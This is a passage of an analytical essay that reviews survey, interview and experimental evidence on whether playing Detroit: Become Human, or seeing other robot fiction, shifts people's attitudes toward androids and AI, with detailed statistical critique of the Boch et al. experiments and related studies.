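*Detroit* does ask its players directly. Besides greeting them, Chloe offers a voluntary questionnaire about technology, and the percentages became a popular news item when the game came out in 2018. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reported the answers just before release, when only journalists and online influencers had the game. GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018) copied out the first ten questions and their results on 21 June, about four weeks after release. These are the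 five questions that bear on AI:

| Question | Press and influencers, before release | Players, 21 June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Would you consider a relationship with an android that looks human? | 63% yes, 19% no | 65% yes, 17% no |
| Would you let an android take care of your children? | 50% yes, 22% no | 50% yes, 24% no |
| Would you let a machine perform emergency surgery on you? | 79% yes, 8% no | 73% yes, 11% no |
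| Could technology become a threat to mankind? | 79% yes | 72% yes, 18% no |
| Could machines one day develop consciousness? | not reported | 71% yes, 13% no |

Soon after the game's release, 67% of surveyed players said they would have a relationship with an android, according to COGconnected's *Detroit: Become Human Survey Proves Most Players Would Have Android Relations* (2018). COGconnected also noted that the question doesn't specify what kind of relationship.

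The wording matters even more for the threat question. CGMagazine says 79% agreed that *machines* will one day become a threat to humanity, but GamingPH records the question as asking about *technology*. Someone thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could say yes without worrying about AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many players feared androids.

The questionnaire covers three of the four beliefs that a game might change: whether machines could be conscious, whether the player would accept one in daily life and, loosely, whether machines are dangerous. None of the first ten questions asks whether androids deserve rights, which is strange because that is the game's main subject.

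Many players accepted androids but also worried about technology. If the same players answered both questions, at least 22% said both that they would let an android look after their children and that technology could threaten mankind. That is the smallest overlap the percentages allow, and the real one was probably larger.

When players answered also matters, because the published percentages combine players who answered the questions about androids after a scene or two with those who answered after finishing the game. According to Quantic Dream, the full questionnaire has 13 questions. The first ten contain no spoilers, and Chloe can ask them on the menu from early in the game. She offers each question on three visits in a row, then moves on if the player ignores it. The last three become available only after the story ends, and one of those depends on what happened to Kara. Players can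 also open the questionnaire themselves at any later time.

The survey measures players' opinions at some unknown point during or after play but doesn't measure how they changed, and it has no control group. The small differences in the table aren't evidence of change either. The share who saw technology as a threat fell from 79% to 72% between the press previews and late June, but the second figure includes many ordinary customers who hadn't answered the first time.

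The 71% who thought machines could become conscious are hard to compare with the 35% of American adults who thought sentient AI was possible in Pauketat and colleagues' survey, because almost everything about the two surveys differs, including the year, the countries and the wording. *Detroit*'s players had also chosen to buy a game about conscious androids. When asked which technology they most looked forward to, 36% chose androids, the most common answer, ahead of brain-connected devices, space tourism and flying cars.

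The interviewer may also influence the answers, because she is herself an android that looks human. She looks straight at players as she asks whether they could have a relationship with such an android. People often shade their answers to please whoever is asking, and some players may do so even when they know the interviewer is scripted.

The studio says the questionnaire received "millions of answers from all over the world". That makes it far larger than any academic survey of the subject, but its size does not fix these problems. Researchers later reused some of its items in an experiment, where they could at least compare groups.

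According to CGMagazine, 83% of the journalists and influencers in the early sample said that no moment in the game had resonated with them personally, which fits badly with the game's reputation. They may have been rushing to finish their reviews, but a game that leaves most of its audience unmoved is unlikely to change their minds.

### What players say about their choices

Interviews can reveal some of the motives that the percentages leave out. *"I Don't Want To Shoot The Android"* (Arrambide et al., 2022) is the most relevant interview study. It combined interviews of 19 *Detroit* players with a standard moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to values such as care, fairness and authority. According to Lagrange's summary, players used their own moral intuitions to make decisions in the game, and were also influenced by how much they cared about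 the characters.

In this account, players' existing attitudes shaped how they played *Detroit*. People who already disliked cruelty avoided it in the game, and their refusal to shoot an android may show only that they don't like shooting anyone who looks helpless. The game could still have influenced players' attitudes, but interviews about why people made their choices aren't designed to detect that.

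Lagrange's larger survey had similar results. Players rated possible reasons for their choices from 0 to 7. Doing what they themselves would do had the highest average, 5.50, followed by helping a favourite character at 4.50. Following the character's own personality averaged only 3.62. Choosing the worst option to see what would happen averaged 1.00, at least for the first playthrough. Most of these players seem to have put themselves in the android's position and acted as themselves, rather than trying to think like an android.

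This finding is slightly awkward for anyone who hopes the game teaches people to take a machine's perspective. *Perspective-taking* means deliberately imagining another being's thoughts and feelings. A player who asks what they would do in Kara's place can finish the story without wondering whether a machine's experience, if it had any, would be anything like their own.

Players do become attached to the androids. In *But They're My Avatar* (2020), Craig, Edwards and Edwards interviewed players (18, by Lagrange's count) about the reasons for their decisions and looked for signs of *character attachment*, a player's feeling of connection with a character. The two themes that emerged were the avatar's emotions, or lack of them, and strategy.

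Kara, Markus and Connor can all die, and when Kara or Markus does, the game continues without that part of the story. Keeping either of them alive therefore also keeps more of the game available. Lagrange's participants gave an average of 5.22 out of 7 when asked whether the possibility of death had changed how they played. A player who tries hard to protect Kara might love her or might want to see her remaining chapters, and quite possibly both.

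Even the origin of the attachment study illustrates self-selection. In *Robots, AI, Automation, and Those Who Define Them*, Craig (2021) recalls buying a PlayStation 4 just for *Detroit*, "because robots are cool".

### Unequal sympathy

Players also don't sympathise with all three heroes equally. When Lagrange asked how much they had felt in each character's shoes, Connor averaged 5.61 out of 7, Markus 4.92 and Kara 4.84. The gap between Connor and Kara has an effect size of about 0.4. Answers varied widely for all three characters.

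Connor would be an unlikely favourite if the game worked by making people side with androids as an oppressed group, since he spends much of the game hunting other androids.

Lagrange offers two explanations. Connor is the only one of the three who may or may not become a deviant, so the player has unusual influence over who he becomes. He is also the only white male protagonist, while the game defines Kara, its only playable woman, mostly by her care for Alice. The survey doesn't show whether either explanation is right. But both concern what makes a character appealing and have little to do with beliefs about machines.

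The question is also limited because feeling in someone's shoes is closer to identification than to moral concern. A person can feel sorry for Kara without feeling like her. Lagrange's participants did rate empathy for the characters very highly as a source of enjoyment, at 6.28, but they enjoyed caring about these three individuals, and that concern may not extend to androids in general or to real AI systems.

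Lagrange asked about the game's effects on decision-making outside it, such as whether players had since imagined a flowchart while making important choices in their own lives. The average answer was 2.57 out of 7, and the wide spread suggests that a few people felt this strongly and many not at all. The questionnaire also invited players to write down any issues the game had made them more sensitive to. This was the closest question to whether they had changed their minds, but the published results contain nothing about attitudes to AI.

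For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Latvia, Grīnberga (2023) analyzed the story of *Detroit* and surveyed players in Facebook and Reddit communities about how the game portrays androids and their dealings with humans. Players' opinions of the portrayal are separate from their opinions of AI, since a player could admire the portrayal and still consider it pure fantasy.

The direct evidence from *Detroit*'s players does not measure whether playing changed anyone's attitude to real AI. The choice totals count actions, the interviews explore reasons, and Lagrange's survey measures immersion and empathy.

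Players can like *Detroit*'s androids and still have doubts about real AI. A writer for Tom's Guide (2026), a self-described sceptic who mostly avoids using AI, replayed the game and admired how human the androids seemed, citing Connor's gentleness with a St Bernard and his habit of playing with a coin when he was bored. The game made the writer wonder how close real AI was to becoming sentient.

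## What happened when players' attitudes were tested in experiments?

Only one research team appears to have had people play as an android and then measured what they thought of androids. *Playing with Morality*, a manuscript by Boch, Bethany Jackson, Dean McDonnell, Gray Atherton, Michel Belyk and Liam Cross, reports two experiments with *Detroit*. Boch (2025) reproduces it in *From Pixels to Principles*, a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich. The manuscript was under review when Boch submitted the dissertation in March 2025, and no journal appears to have published it since.

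All 85 students in the experiments played as Kara, an android. Some played a more emotional part of her story for half an hour, and others played a calmer part. The researchers could therefore test whether the more emotional part changed attitudes more, but not whether playing as an android changes attitudes more than doing something else.

### Five questions, asked twice

The first experiment tested 35 students aged 18 to 50 (average 24) at the Dun Laoghaire Institute of Art, Design and Technology in Ireland. The researchers randomly assigned 18 to the experimental group and 17 to the control group, while balancing the numbers of men and women.

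Each student first answered, on paper, the five questions about AI from Chloe's survey, which covered relationships with androids, android childcare, emergency surgery by machines, technology as a threat to mankind, and machine consciousness. The researchers scored "yes" as 2, "don't know" as 1 and "no" as 0, but reversed the scores for the threat question. Each student then played two chapters as Kara, which took 15 to 35 minutes, and answered the same questions again, with the first sheet face down so that nobody could copy from it.

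Both groups looked after Alice, but the researchers say only the experimental group played a chapter in which Kara grapples with whether a machine can be conscious. They don't name the chapter, but it was presumably "A Stormy Night", in which Kara breaks through the wall, because they used that one when they repeated the design.

The emotional version did bring players closer to Kara. Across three questions, such as how afraid they felt when something scary happened to her, its players averaged 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.05 in the control group. This difference is large (an effect size of about 0.8) and fits the earlier finding that events in a game readily change a player's relationship with the character.

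Across all 35 students, two of the five beliefs changed significantly. The average answer on android childcare rose from 0.54 to 1.11, and the average on machine consciousness rose from 1.06 to 1.29. The answers on relationships, surgery and the threat from technology did not change significantly.

### Significant in one group only

The researchers also looked at each group separately. Acceptance of android childcare had risen significantly in both, but belief in machine consciousness had risen significantly only in the experimental group. They took this as a sign that the emotional chapter, with its conscious-seeming android, had changed players' minds about consciousness, but the numbers don't support that conclusion.

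Boch gives averages and spreads to two or three decimal places. With so few people and only three possible scores, this is enough to work out how many students in each group gave each answer:

| Question and group | When | Yes | Don't know | No | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare, control (17) | Before | 1 | 3 | 13 | 0.29 |
| | After | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Childcare, experimental (18) | Before | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.78 |
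| | After | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.39 |
| Consciousness, control (17) | Before | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1.12 |
| | After | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1.35 |
| Consciousness, experimental (18) | Before | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| | After | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1.22 |

Answers about consciousness changed almost equally in the two groups. In each, two more people said "yes" afterward and two fewer said "no". The average rose by 0.24 in the control group, which played the calmer chapters, and by 0.22 in the experimental group.

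Both groups gained four points in total, but only the experimental group's rise was significant, because its answers changed more evenly and uneven changes are harder to tell apart from chance. In the experimental group, four people moved up one step and the other fourteen gave the same answer as before, which is the only pattern that fits the published figures. The control group's changes were more uneven. For example, two people may have jumped from "no" to "yes", or several may have moved up while one or two moved down. The p-value was about 16% in the control group and 4% in the experimental group. If one of the four people in the experimental group had kept their first answer, that group's result would not have been significant either.

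*Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* (Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston, 2017) warns medical researchers against this common mistake with an invented example. Two groups of trainee doctors practise examining patients in different ways and then take two tests, a week apart. One group leads by 0.91 points on the first test and by 0.93 on the second. The first lead is significant (a p-value of 3.7%) and the second isn't (11.6%), so a careless reader might conclude that the advantage faded. But a direct test of whether the lead changed gives a p-value of 95%, which is no evidence of change.

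The remedy is to test the difference between the groups' changes. For childcare, the published figures allow a rough version of this test. The experimental group gained 0.61 and the control group 0.53. Each gain has a *standard error*, which is roughly how much it would vary from one sample of students to another. These come to 0.18 and 0.19, and combining them gives a standard error for the difference:

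√(0.18² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.27.

The difference is 0.61 − 0.53 = 0.08, or about 0.3 standard errors, and it would need to be about 2 to count as significant. Boch and the other researchers write that the change in childcare answers "seems greater" in the experimental group, but one student switching from "no" to "yes" would add more than 0.08 to a group's average.

The table also shows that the groups differed before anyone played. Six people in the experimental group would already have trusted an android with their children, compared with one in the control group. A gap like that can easily arise by chance with groups this small, and asking everyone beforehand let the researchers see it. If they had asked only afterwards, they would have found averages of 1.39 and 0.82, an effect size of nearly 0.7, and might have concluded that the emotional chapter caused a gap that was mostly there already.

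### Why the childcare answers rose

The largest change of belief in either experiment was a rise in acceptance of android childcare. The share of students saying "yes" went from a fifth to over two-fifths in about half an hour, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The researchers' explanation is that playing changed attitudes only about the kinds of things players had done in the game. Players had just looked after a child as the android Kara, so they became more willing to leave a child with an android. They had not performed surgery or had a romance as Kara, and their answers to questions about those stayed about the same. This explanation is sensible, and it fits with the Czech experiment on the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans, where players' views on the expulsion itself shifted more lastingly than their general views.

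The evidence for it is still weak, because answers to the remaining questions might have stayed the same for other reasons. Most students already accepted robot surgery, so that average had little room to rise. The researchers suspect that the word "relationship" made people think of romance, when some might have welcomed an android friend. Only seven of 35 said "yes" to childcare at the start, so that average had the most room to rise.

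The results on consciousness fit the domain-specific explanation less well. If beliefs follow the themes a player has met, the group whose chapter raised the question of consciousness should have changed more than the group whose chapters didn't, but both changed by the same amount. Perhaps any time spent as Kara makes machine consciousness seem more plausible, but then the change is less specific than the researchers suggest.

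The game might not have caused the rises, or it might have caused them without making androids seem better. Seeing the same question twice in an hour can change people's answers, and players who have just controlled a devoted android nanny can tell which answer about childcare would please the researcher. The alternative to Kara in the story is Todd, a violent father with a drug problem, so some players may have concluded only that an android would look after a child better than he does.

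Even if the change was real, it only means the students became more accepting of androids. They became more willing to use androids as childminders, which an android owner in *Detroit* would also be willing to do. None of the five questions was about whether an android's own interests matter.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether playing changes people's views on AI danger. Its only relevant question was about technology in general, and the manuscript gives no averages for it. The researchers suggest that fears about technology are too deep-seated for a short game to change. They may be right, but the question also had only three possible answers, so it could miss changes in how worried people were. Someone who already thought technology could threaten mankind would have answered "yes" both times, even if they were twice as worried after playing.

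### A stormy night or a quieter one

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 50 volunteers aged 18 to 29, about two-thirds of them women, on the campus of Edge Hill University in England. The researchers wanted a larger sample and stricter timing. They also wanted some measure of behaviour, because people may not know or admit what they think of androids.

Everyone played "A New Home" for 15 minutes, doing housework as Kara. Then, for ten minutes, half played "A Stormy Night", in which Kara has to rescue Alice from Todd, and half played "Fugitives", in which Kara and Alice have escaped and need somewhere to sleep. "Fugitives" is calmer but not neutral, because the player is still an android protecting a frightened child. If the two chapters had similar effects on attitudes, comparing the groups would not reveal them.

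After playing, the students answered questions about Kara and about androids. Those who had played "A Stormy Night" felt more strongly about her on all four questions, with effect sizes between 0.51 and 0.79. For instance, they expected to be more upset if she died.

The researchers took the questions about androids from an existing questionnaire on assumptions about robots and adapted them so that people answered most items on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the differences between the groups. The effect sizes are from the manuscript, except that three obvious misprints (47 for childcare; 2.9 for nursing, teaching or social work; and 2 for ethical issues) have been corrected to match the t values. A positive number means a higher score after "A Stormy Night", except in the last two rows, where the direction is unclear.

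| Item | Effect size | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Androids as platonic partners at home | 0.88 | Yes |
| Willingness to have sex with an android | 0.83 | Yes |
| Androids as romantic partners | 0.71 | Yes |
| Androids caring for children | 0.47 | No |
| Androids as beneficial to society | 0.43 | No |
| Androids as friends of humans | 0.41 | No |
| Androids in life-or-death hospital tasks | 0.39 | No |
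| Androids in nursing, teaching or social work | 0.29 | No |
| Androids doing housework | 0.27 | No |
| How much autonomy androids should have | 0.23 | No |
| How androids should be treated | 0.17 | No |
| How much emotional capacity androids should have | 0.03 | No |
| Androids raising ethical issues | 0.2 | No |
| Androids as an offence against nature | 0.18 | No |

The item about treatment came closest in either experiment to measuring moral consideration. Its scale seems to have run from "equal to tools" through "equal to pets" to "equal to humans", and it shows one of the smallest differences in the table. The other most relevant item is autonomy, because an android with more of it could refuse orders. That difference was also small.

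All three significant items concern androids as companions. The manuscript doesn't report group averages for them, so the size of the change is hard to judge. For example, if a group's average score on romance rose from 5 to 20 out of 100, its members would have become less repelled by the idea but still wouldn't find it attractive.

These results also fit poorly with the domain-specific explanation. "A Stormy Night" is about rescuing a child from a violent man and contains nothing about love or sex between humans and androids, yet its players differed most on those subjects. The difference on childcare, which the chapter is about, fell just short of significance. Both groups had looked after Alice, so that explanation wouldn't predict much of a gap on childcare, but it wouldn't predict one on romance either.

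The Edge Hill experiment found no significant difference in attitudes to androids as caregivers and included no questions about machine consciousness. Yet in their closing discussion, the researchers write that it suggests more openness to androids in caregiving roles and an influence on beliefs about machine consciousness. They also play down their clearest results, which were on companionship. They seem to have interpreted the second experiment to fit the conclusions of the first.

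The Irish experiment doesn't support the companionship results. Students' answers to its question about having a relationship with an android didn't change significantly, which the researchers explained by saying that students had probably taken the question to be about romance. If playing Kara's most emotional chapter makes people markedly more open to romance with androids, those answers should have changed.

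### Meeting an android in virtual reality

The Edge Hill students then put on a headset and met an android. It asked them personal questions, such as where they came from, and invited them to choose one of three places to stand. The researchers filmed them because they thought someone who had become more comfortable with androids might stand nearer to it, wave back or copy its gestures.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how close they stood, whether they waved or how much they mimicked the android. They also did not differ significantly in trust, which was measured by letting each student give the android any part of an imaginary £100 to invest. Because the money wasn't real, students lost nothing by being generous. The difference between the amounts given by the "Stormy Night" group and the other group had an effect size of 0.32 (p = 0.26).

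The researchers point out that the android in the headset looked mechanical, whereas those in *Detroit* look human. They suggest that the Proteus effect may carry over only to machines that resemble the player's avatar. They didn't test this, because no participant met a human-looking android. If they are right, players are unlikely to extend their sympathy to chatbots or most other AI in use today, which has no face or body.

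Students who had played "A Stormy Night" spoke faster, with a less regular rhythm, and produced more syllables. The manuscript also reports that they paused more, but the test statistic for pauses has the opposite sign to the one for speed, so they may have paused less. The researchers interpret these differences as signs of deeper thought or stronger emotion, but they could also come from excitement left over from a fight with Todd a few minutes earlier. Without a way to connect fast speech to an opinion about androids, these measurements don't reveal much about attitudes.

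### Who is to blame for a drowning?

The last task in the headset was a set of moral dilemmas. A ship has sunk, and a man and an android are struggling in the water. In one version the man pushes the android back in and it drowns, and in the other the android does this to the man. Students had to decide whether the survivor was guilty.

People who had played "A Stormy Night" were more likely to find the android guilty of a crime for drowning the man, with an effect size of 0.59. They were not significantly more likely to find the man guilty of a crime for drowning the android (0.09) or to call it murder (0.31).

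Playing the emotional chapter was associated with more blame for the android but no clear increase in protection for it. This result is fragile, but it is the most interesting in either experiment because sympathy for androids would be expected to make players excuse the android and condemn the man. Blaming something means treating it as able to choose, and a player who has just made Kara defy an order may well find it easier to hold androids responsible for what they do. The same player may still think an android's death matters little.

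If the result held up, playing as an android would make players see machines more as agents without making them think people owe machines more. Holding a machine responsible for killing a man is closer to seeing AI as dangerous than to supporting AI rights.

This result is weak evidence. Its p-value was 4.2%, in an experiment with more than thirty comparisons. The question's wording also confuses law with morality. Murder is by definition the killing of a person, so a student could think that drowning an android is terribly wrong and still answer, correctly, that it isn't murder under any present law. The question about the android drowning a man has a similar problem, since courts don't try machines, but it is easier to give a moral answer to that one because the victim is human.

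### Experienced players in one group

The Edge Hill experiment has more basic weaknesses than its sample size or wording: it did not assign students to chapters at random, and it did not ask them about androids before the game. The researchers asked the students how well they knew *Detroit* and put the more experienced ones in the "Stormy Night" group. A difference between the groups afterwards could therefore come from the chapter or from one group having more *Detroit* players.

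People who have already chosen to play a long game about sympathetic androids may well be more open to living with one. They would probably also care more about Kara, whom some of them had met before. In the Irish experiment, the four students who knew the game scored 4.24 for their connection with her, against 3.30 for everyone else. The difference was about one standard deviation. It narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), but four people are too few to rule out a real difference.

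How much this matters depends on how many experienced players there were at Edge Hill, which the manuscript doesn't give. If they were as rare as in Ireland, there would have been five or six, all in a group of 25. If each of them scored a full standard deviation higher than other people on every question, they would raise the group's average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That could account for many of the smaller differences in the table but not for 0.88. If half the group had played before, their scores would account for much more. The groups may also have differed by chance, as they did in Ireland, but we can't check this without answers from before the game.

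The number of comparisons is a smaller problem than it first appears. The researchers tested 14 items about androids, four about Kara and about 15 aspects of behaviour and judgement. If the groups didn't differ, one or two of these roughly 33 tests should have come out significant by chance, but twelve did. Answers to similar questions tend to go together, so the twelve aren't independent pieces of evidence, but the two groups probably did differ in some real way. The experiment can't establish whether ten minutes with Todd caused the difference.

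The individual results are less secure than the total. For most of the items about Kara and androids, the researchers used the more lenient one-tailed tests. Under the usual two-tailed test, the difference on the question about being touched if Kara died would no longer be significant. A simple correction for testing 14 items about androids is to divide the 5% threshold by 14, which gives about 0.36%. At that threshold, with a two-tailed test, only the item on platonic partners remains significant, and only barely. The manuscript doesn't mention a plan registered in advance that would show which results the researchers cared about most, although its introduction recommends such plans.

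The results contain other misprints besides those corrected in the table. One p-value appears as 1.55, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The t values for platonic and sexual partners appear as −31.1 and −29.2, but with 25 people in each group, an effect size of 0.88 corresponds to a t value of about 3.1, so the decimal points are evidently misplaced. The effect size for speech rhythm appears as 0.037, where the t value implies something close to 1. A careful journal editor would catch these errors, and most are easy to correct by checking each number against those around it, but they suggest that nobody had yet checked the results line by line.

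### What groups this small can detect

An experiment with 25 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect size is at least about 0.8. For the Irish groups, it would have to be nearly 1. Kolek and colleagues' meta-analysis found that games had an average effect of 0.24 on explicit attitudes. If "A Stormy Night" had that effect compared with a neutral game, an experiment the size of the one at Edge Hill would detect it about one time in eight on a two-tailed test. The effect would presumably be smaller if the comparison were another of Kara's chapters.

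So the non-significant results don't show that playing has no influence. The item on how androids should be treated had an effect size of 0.17, but the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The emotional chapter might have made people noticeably less considerate towards androids, or much more considerate.

The researchers also reported a second kind of test, the *Bayes factor*, for the results closest to significance. It compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, in this case that the groups differ and that they don't. A factor of 1 means the data fit both equally well, and researchers usually regard anything between 1 and 3 as weak evidence for a difference. The factor was 1.58 for childcare, 1.32 for benefit to society and 1.18 for friendship with humans, so the experiment provided very little evidence either way on these items. The researchers suggest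 in their discussion that a larger sample might have made the differences significant, but it might equally have made them shrink.

As with the refugee study, a significant result from so small a sample is likely to be an overestimate. If the true effect size were 0.3, the observed effect at Edge Hill would have had to be nearly twice as large, about 0.57, to count as significant on a two-tailed test. The figures of 0.7 to 0.9 are therefore weak evidence that an effect exists and not reliable estimates of its size.

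Players in both experiments answered the questions within minutes of playing, or while still in the laboratory. Neither experiment followed up with them, so nobody knows what they thought a week later.

### A stronger claim in the summary

The manuscript's abstract draws the fairly cautious conclusion that games can encourage shifts in attitude in specific domains, but don't change people's views of AI across the board or make people see artificial agents as more morally responsible. But it also describes participants "who played as an AI avatar" as more open to android carers, which gives the impression that other participants had played as something else.

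The summary earlier in the dissertation makes much stronger claims. In it, Boch writes that emotionally charged play led to stronger connections with AI, more positive attitudes to AI as a companion and more willingness to hold AI agents morally responsible, and concludes that narrative games can be "a powerful tool for shaping public perceptions of AI". The claim about responsibility seems to rest on the single drowning dilemma, and it contradicts the abstract. The summary doesn't mention that the groups gave similar answers on autonomy and treatment, or that they trusted the android with similar amounts of money. Someone who read only the summary would think the study had shown that playing *Detroit* changes attitudes to AI, which it didn't test.

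### The missing comparison

The easiest way to improve the Irish experiment would be to repeat it with a third group that never plays as an android. The control group in the *A Path Out* experiment, which played a murder mystery, is a good model. Students in the new group would answer the five questions, play a detective story with human characters for half an hour, and then answer the questions again.

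If their average on childcare also rose by about half a point, the rise in the Irish experiment came from thinking about the question twice or from trying to please the researcher, not from Kara's story. If their average stayed the same, playing as Kara, or at least seeing her story, made people more willing to leave a child with an android. Either result would be more informative than another comparison between two of her chapters.

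A fourth group could test the domain-specific explanation properly by playing as Connor, the police android, in chapters without any childcare. If the explanation is right, Kara's players should become more accepting of android nannies and Connor's players more accepting of android detectives, with little change in either group's views on the other subject. If both groups become more accepting of both, the change is general. The questionnaire would also need questions on android policing, on whether an android's suffering matters, and on whether capable machines might escape human control, because answers to the existing five questions can't show whether a player has learned to care about androids or to find them useful.

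The main obstacle is the number of players needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 between any two groups, the researchers would need about 270 people in each, or more than a thousand across all four. Testing that many people for half an hour each on a PlayStation in a university laboratory would take a very long time. Asking people about their attitudes before they play reduces the number needed, by an amount that depends on how consistent their answers are.

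## Do films, stories and imagined perspectives change views of robots and AI?

People can also read about a machine, watch a film about one, or try to imagine its feelings. Researchers find these easier to test than hours of video game play. Their experiments included some measures that the *Detroit* experiments lacked, such as direct questions about moral concern and a follow-up on people's views two weeks later.

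### A worker made of software

Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, tested perspective-taking without a game. They gave 273 American adults a story about an *emulation*, a mind that engineers create by scanning a human brain and building a software model of it. The emulation works in a factory under unpleasant conditions that damage it psychologically, and eventually someone shuts it down because it is obsolete. The story resembles a chapter of *Detroit*, but has no uprising.

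Everyone read the same story. The researchers randomly chose 91 people to take the emulation's perspective and try to feel the full impact of what it had been through. They asked another 89 to stay objective and detached, and gave the other 93 no instruction.

Afterwards, participants said how much moral concern they thought they should show emulations. They also answered six questions about *substratism*, the researchers' word for prejudice against a being because of what its mind is made of. One item reads "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans."

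Two further measures covered how people felt about the emulation in the story. *Empathic concern* was the average of six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness. For *self-other overlap*, a measure of closeness, people chose from seven pairs of circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping. All four measures ran from 1 to 7, and these are the averages:

| Measure | Took its perspective | No instruction | Stayed objective |
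|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism (lower is kinder) | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that taking the emulation's perspective would improve moral attitudes compared with both other groups, but it didn't. Moral concern was practically the same in all three groups, and the small differences in substratism could easily be due to chance.

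The experiment was large enough for this to be informative. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the effect of the instruction on moral concern, compared with no instruction, is probably between −0.34 and 0.24. The top of that range equals the average effect of games on explicit attitudes in Kolek and colleagues' meta-analysis, so the instruction probably did less than a typical game. The range for substratism is −0.17 to 0.41 (counting less prejudice as positive), so a real benefit is more plausible there.

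One likely reason for the result is that people given no instruction were already imagining the emulation's feelings. They rated how much they had focused on those feelings at 3.40 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.80 for people told to take its perspective and 2.71 for people told to stay objective. A sad story about a mistreated worker apparently produces most of this focus without any instruction. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues that found something similar for empathy towards humans. People told to take another person's perspective seem to show more empathy mostly because researchers compare them with people told to stay objective.

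Participants also found the story hard to believe, rating its believability 2.51 out of 5. In a parallel experiment, 271 other people read about the life and slaughter of a farmed pig and rated that story 4.32. Those told to take the pig's perspective averaged 5.12 for moral concern about farmed pigs, compared with 4.72 for those given no instruction. This gap wasn't significant either (p = 0.08), though it was in the predicted direction. The researchers speculate that telling people to take a perspective helps most when the subject is neither very familiar nor very remote. They suggest that people take a friend's perspective without being told to, while imagining the perspective of software that doesn't exist yet may be so unnatural that the instruction makes little difference.

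Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to games. Everyone read about the suffering emulation, so the experiment can't show whether the story itself changed anyone's mind, only that trying harder to feel what the emulation felt added little. The instruction also asked people to imagine how the emulation felt, whereas most *Detroit* fans in Lagrange's survey said they made the choices they themselves would make. Earlier research that Ladak and colleagues review suggests that imagining yourself in someone's place also produces personal distress, which their instruction didn't produce.

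### More feeling, same verdict

People who took the emulation's perspective felt more compassion for it and closer to it than those who stayed objective. Yet the two groups showed the same level of moral concern, which seems odd because people who felt more compassion and closeness also tended to show more moral concern.

The researchers split the overall difference into parts, using the same kind of calculation as Li and van Berlo's study of Kara. Compared with staying objective, taking the emulation's perspective was associated with a gain of 0.07 in moral concern by way of empathic concern and 0.05 by way of self-other overlap. (These are standardised units, so that measures with different spreads can be compared.) What remained after accounting for both was a difference of 0.14 in favour of staying objective. Together they nearly cancel:

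0.07 + 0.05 − 0.14 = −0.02.

The published total is −0.03, the difference being due to rounding.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that objectivity may have a benefit of its own, and they propose, as a hypothesis for later studies, that encouraging it helps bring nonhuman beings into people's moral concern. Most people have never considered what they owe a software mind. Someone who sets their feelings aside may think it through and conclude that what a mind is made of shouldn't matter. If they are right, a game that appeals to the player's emotions for ten hours might be less persuasive than a calm argument.

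However, the same numbers could appear even if staying objective had no effect. Suppose that soft-hearted people feel more compassion for the emulation and also grant it more moral concern, but that telling people to feel more doesn't change their moral concern. Now compare two people, one from each group, who report the same amount of compassion. The one who was trying to stay detached felt that much despite the instruction, so that person is probably more soft-hearted and will show more moral concern. In the calculation, this difference would look like a benefit of staying objective, and empathy would appear to bring a gain that the instruction never produced.

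The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers assigned participants' instructions but not their feelings. They acknowledge this and advise caution about reading the links as cause and effect. The indirect effect on moral concern through overlap was no longer significant once they adjusted for age, politics and other differences between participants. Taking the emulation's perspective had no significant indirect effects compared with receiving no instruction.

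Either way, people can come to feel more for one fictional machine without granting more moral concern to machines of its kind. The Edge Hill students who played the more emotional chapter of *Detroit* showed much the same pattern. They cared more about Kara but gave similar answers on how androids should be treated.

### A film about a robot carer

The best evidence comparing people who saw a whole story with a robot hero to a control group that did not comes from a film experiment. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, aged 18 to 33, to watch one of two full-length films. *Robot and Frank*, which 29 students watched, is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists interview a man who is building a time machine. Both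 are little-known science fiction films from 2012 with the same audience rating. The students found them about equally absorbing, at 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7.

The robot film gave viewers a clearer idea of what a humanoid service robot is for. They were asked, for example, whether they could name several chores a robot could do for an elderly person. On such questions they scored a point higher than the control group on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a very large effect (about 1.2). When they answered again online about 16 days later, the gap was still 0.97.

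After watching a film about a robot that looks after an old man, viewers could list ways a robot could do this, and they remembered what they had learned. This is the most durable result in any of the research on fictional machines, but the change is modest and unsurprising, since they had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do it.

The researchers also tested whether the film made people more willing to use such a robot, for themselves in old age or for relatives who needed care. Viewers of the robot film scored only 0.16 points higher on this, and 0.12 higher two weeks later. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the first result is compatible with anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

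The paper nevertheless concludes that science fiction leads to "a greater acceptance of this technology". It bases this on another indirect path. The film made the idea of a service robot clearer by 1.00. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more agreement that robots fitted the viewer's own principles, and each point of that went with 0.79 more willingness to use one:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30.

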